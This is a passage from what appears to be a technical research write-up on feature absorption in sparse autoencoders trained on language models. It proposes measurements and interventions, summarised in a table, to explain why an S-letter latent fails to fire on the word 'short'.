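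The size of the shared component may be part of the reason. In the toy autoencoder, the decoder vectors of the parent and child latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If latents 1085 and 6510 have only the S-direction in common, their similarity is 0.12 × 0.6, or 0.07. Switching off latent 1085 would mostly have effects related to the word "short", and a small overlap in the effects on S would be easy to miss.

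In principle, the method can also fail when the later autoencoder has the same exception for "short". Its S-latent is silent on that word, so switching off the earlier "short" latent affects only the later "short" latent. Switching off the earlier S-latent on other words affects only the later S-latent. The two earlier latents therefore have no effects in common, even though both autoencoders show absorption.

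Even a successful version would have provided little evidence on Miller's question. It would have found pairs of latents where one replaces the other, but any of several encoder mechanisms could produce such a pair.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured a letter latent's pre-activation on its exceptions, or its encoder weights on the directions specific to those exceptions, in an autoencoder trained on a language model. Chanin and colleagues showed the negative weight only in toy autoencoders. They suggested comparing encoder and decoder vectors in real ones but left that to future work. *HiPACE* examines real autoencoders for families of related words, such as "fruit" with "apple" and "pear", but it measures their decoder vectors.

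The closest work is *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which studies latents that fire on a noun in a simple prompt but stop firing when adjectives make the prompt more specific. It interprets pre-activations near zero in these latents as a sign that the activation aligns only weakly with the latent, and strongly negative ones as a sign of suppression.

That distinction wouldn't be enough for "short". In the toy autoencoder, the encoder vector f_S − f_short gives a pre-activation of exactly zero on the exception. This would look like weak alignment by the study's criterion, although the activation contains f_S at full strength and the encoder cancels it. To tell cancellation from weak alignment, one has to know what each part of the activation contributes to the pre-activation.

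For latent 6510, one could extend the split into a probe term and a remainder. Take the decoder vector of latent 1085, remove its component along the S-probe, and scale the rest to length one. Call the result u. It is an estimate of the direction peculiar to "short", and because it is perpendicular to p, the dot product in latent 6510's pre-activation divides exactly:

w · a = (a · p)(w · p) + (a · u)(w · u) + (everything else)

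If the latent subtracts f_short, the first term should be about as large on "short" as on other S-words, and the second should be clearly negative. If the shared direction is weak, the first term should be small and the second close to zero.

Since u comes from a decoder vector, it may include properties common to many words. The S-latent might have a negative weight on those properties simply because they are rare among S-words. One should therefore repeat the calculation for S-words that have their own latent but still make latent 6510 fire. Only the missed words should have a large negative second term.

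A check that uses only the weights would take less compute. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 autoencoders without recording any activations. One could similarly multiply latent 6510's encoder vector by the token embedding of every S-word and see whether "short" ranks unusually low. But four blocks have changed the activation by layer 3, so "short" could still be an exception there even if its embedding ranks normally.

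### Tests that would separate the explanations

Besides measuring the two terms, one can intervene on the input or the encoder. To remove the child's component from the input, one subtracts (a · u)u from the activation before encoding. If the S-latent's encoder has a negative weight on the child's direction, this raises the S-latent's pre-activation and should make it fire. In a TopK autoencoder, the subtraction could also make the S-latent fire by lowering a competing latent's pre-activation, in which case the S-latent's own pre-activation would stay about the same.

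The important quantity when lowering the threshold is how far it has to fall before the latent fires. TopK has no fixed threshold, so the equivalent is to raise k.

Deleting a competing latent tests whether competition silenced a feature only if the deletion happens before the encoder ranks the latents. The published ablations of latent 1085 came after that ranking, so they don't test this.

The table lists the predictions for an S-latent that is silent on "short". In the "bias or threshold" row, the dot product is slightly lower than on other S-words, for no reason specific to "short", and falls below a strict cut-off. The last row summarizes the published evidence.

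| Explanation | Pre-activation on "short" | Weight on the child's direction | Remove the child's component | Lower the threshold | Delete the rival latent before encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shared component | Low, because the probe term is small | About zero | Still silent | Fires once the drop matches the missing f_S | Still silent |
| Negative weight | Low, although the probe term is normal | Clearly negative | Fires, with a higher pre-activation | Usually fires only after a large drop, when many words without S fire too | Still silent |
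| Bias or threshold | Just below the cut-off | About zero | Usually still silent | Fires after a small drop | Still silent |
| Competition at encoding (TopK) | As high as on other S-words | About zero | Fires if this removes the rival, with about the same pre-activation | No fixed threshold; fires if k is raised enough | Fires if this frees a place |
| **Has the test been run?** | Toy autoencoders only; a related study covers other latents | Toy autoencoders only | Toy autoencoders only, by comparing inputs with and without the child | No published test on letter latents | No published test for TopK; for JumpReLU the formula rules out any effect |
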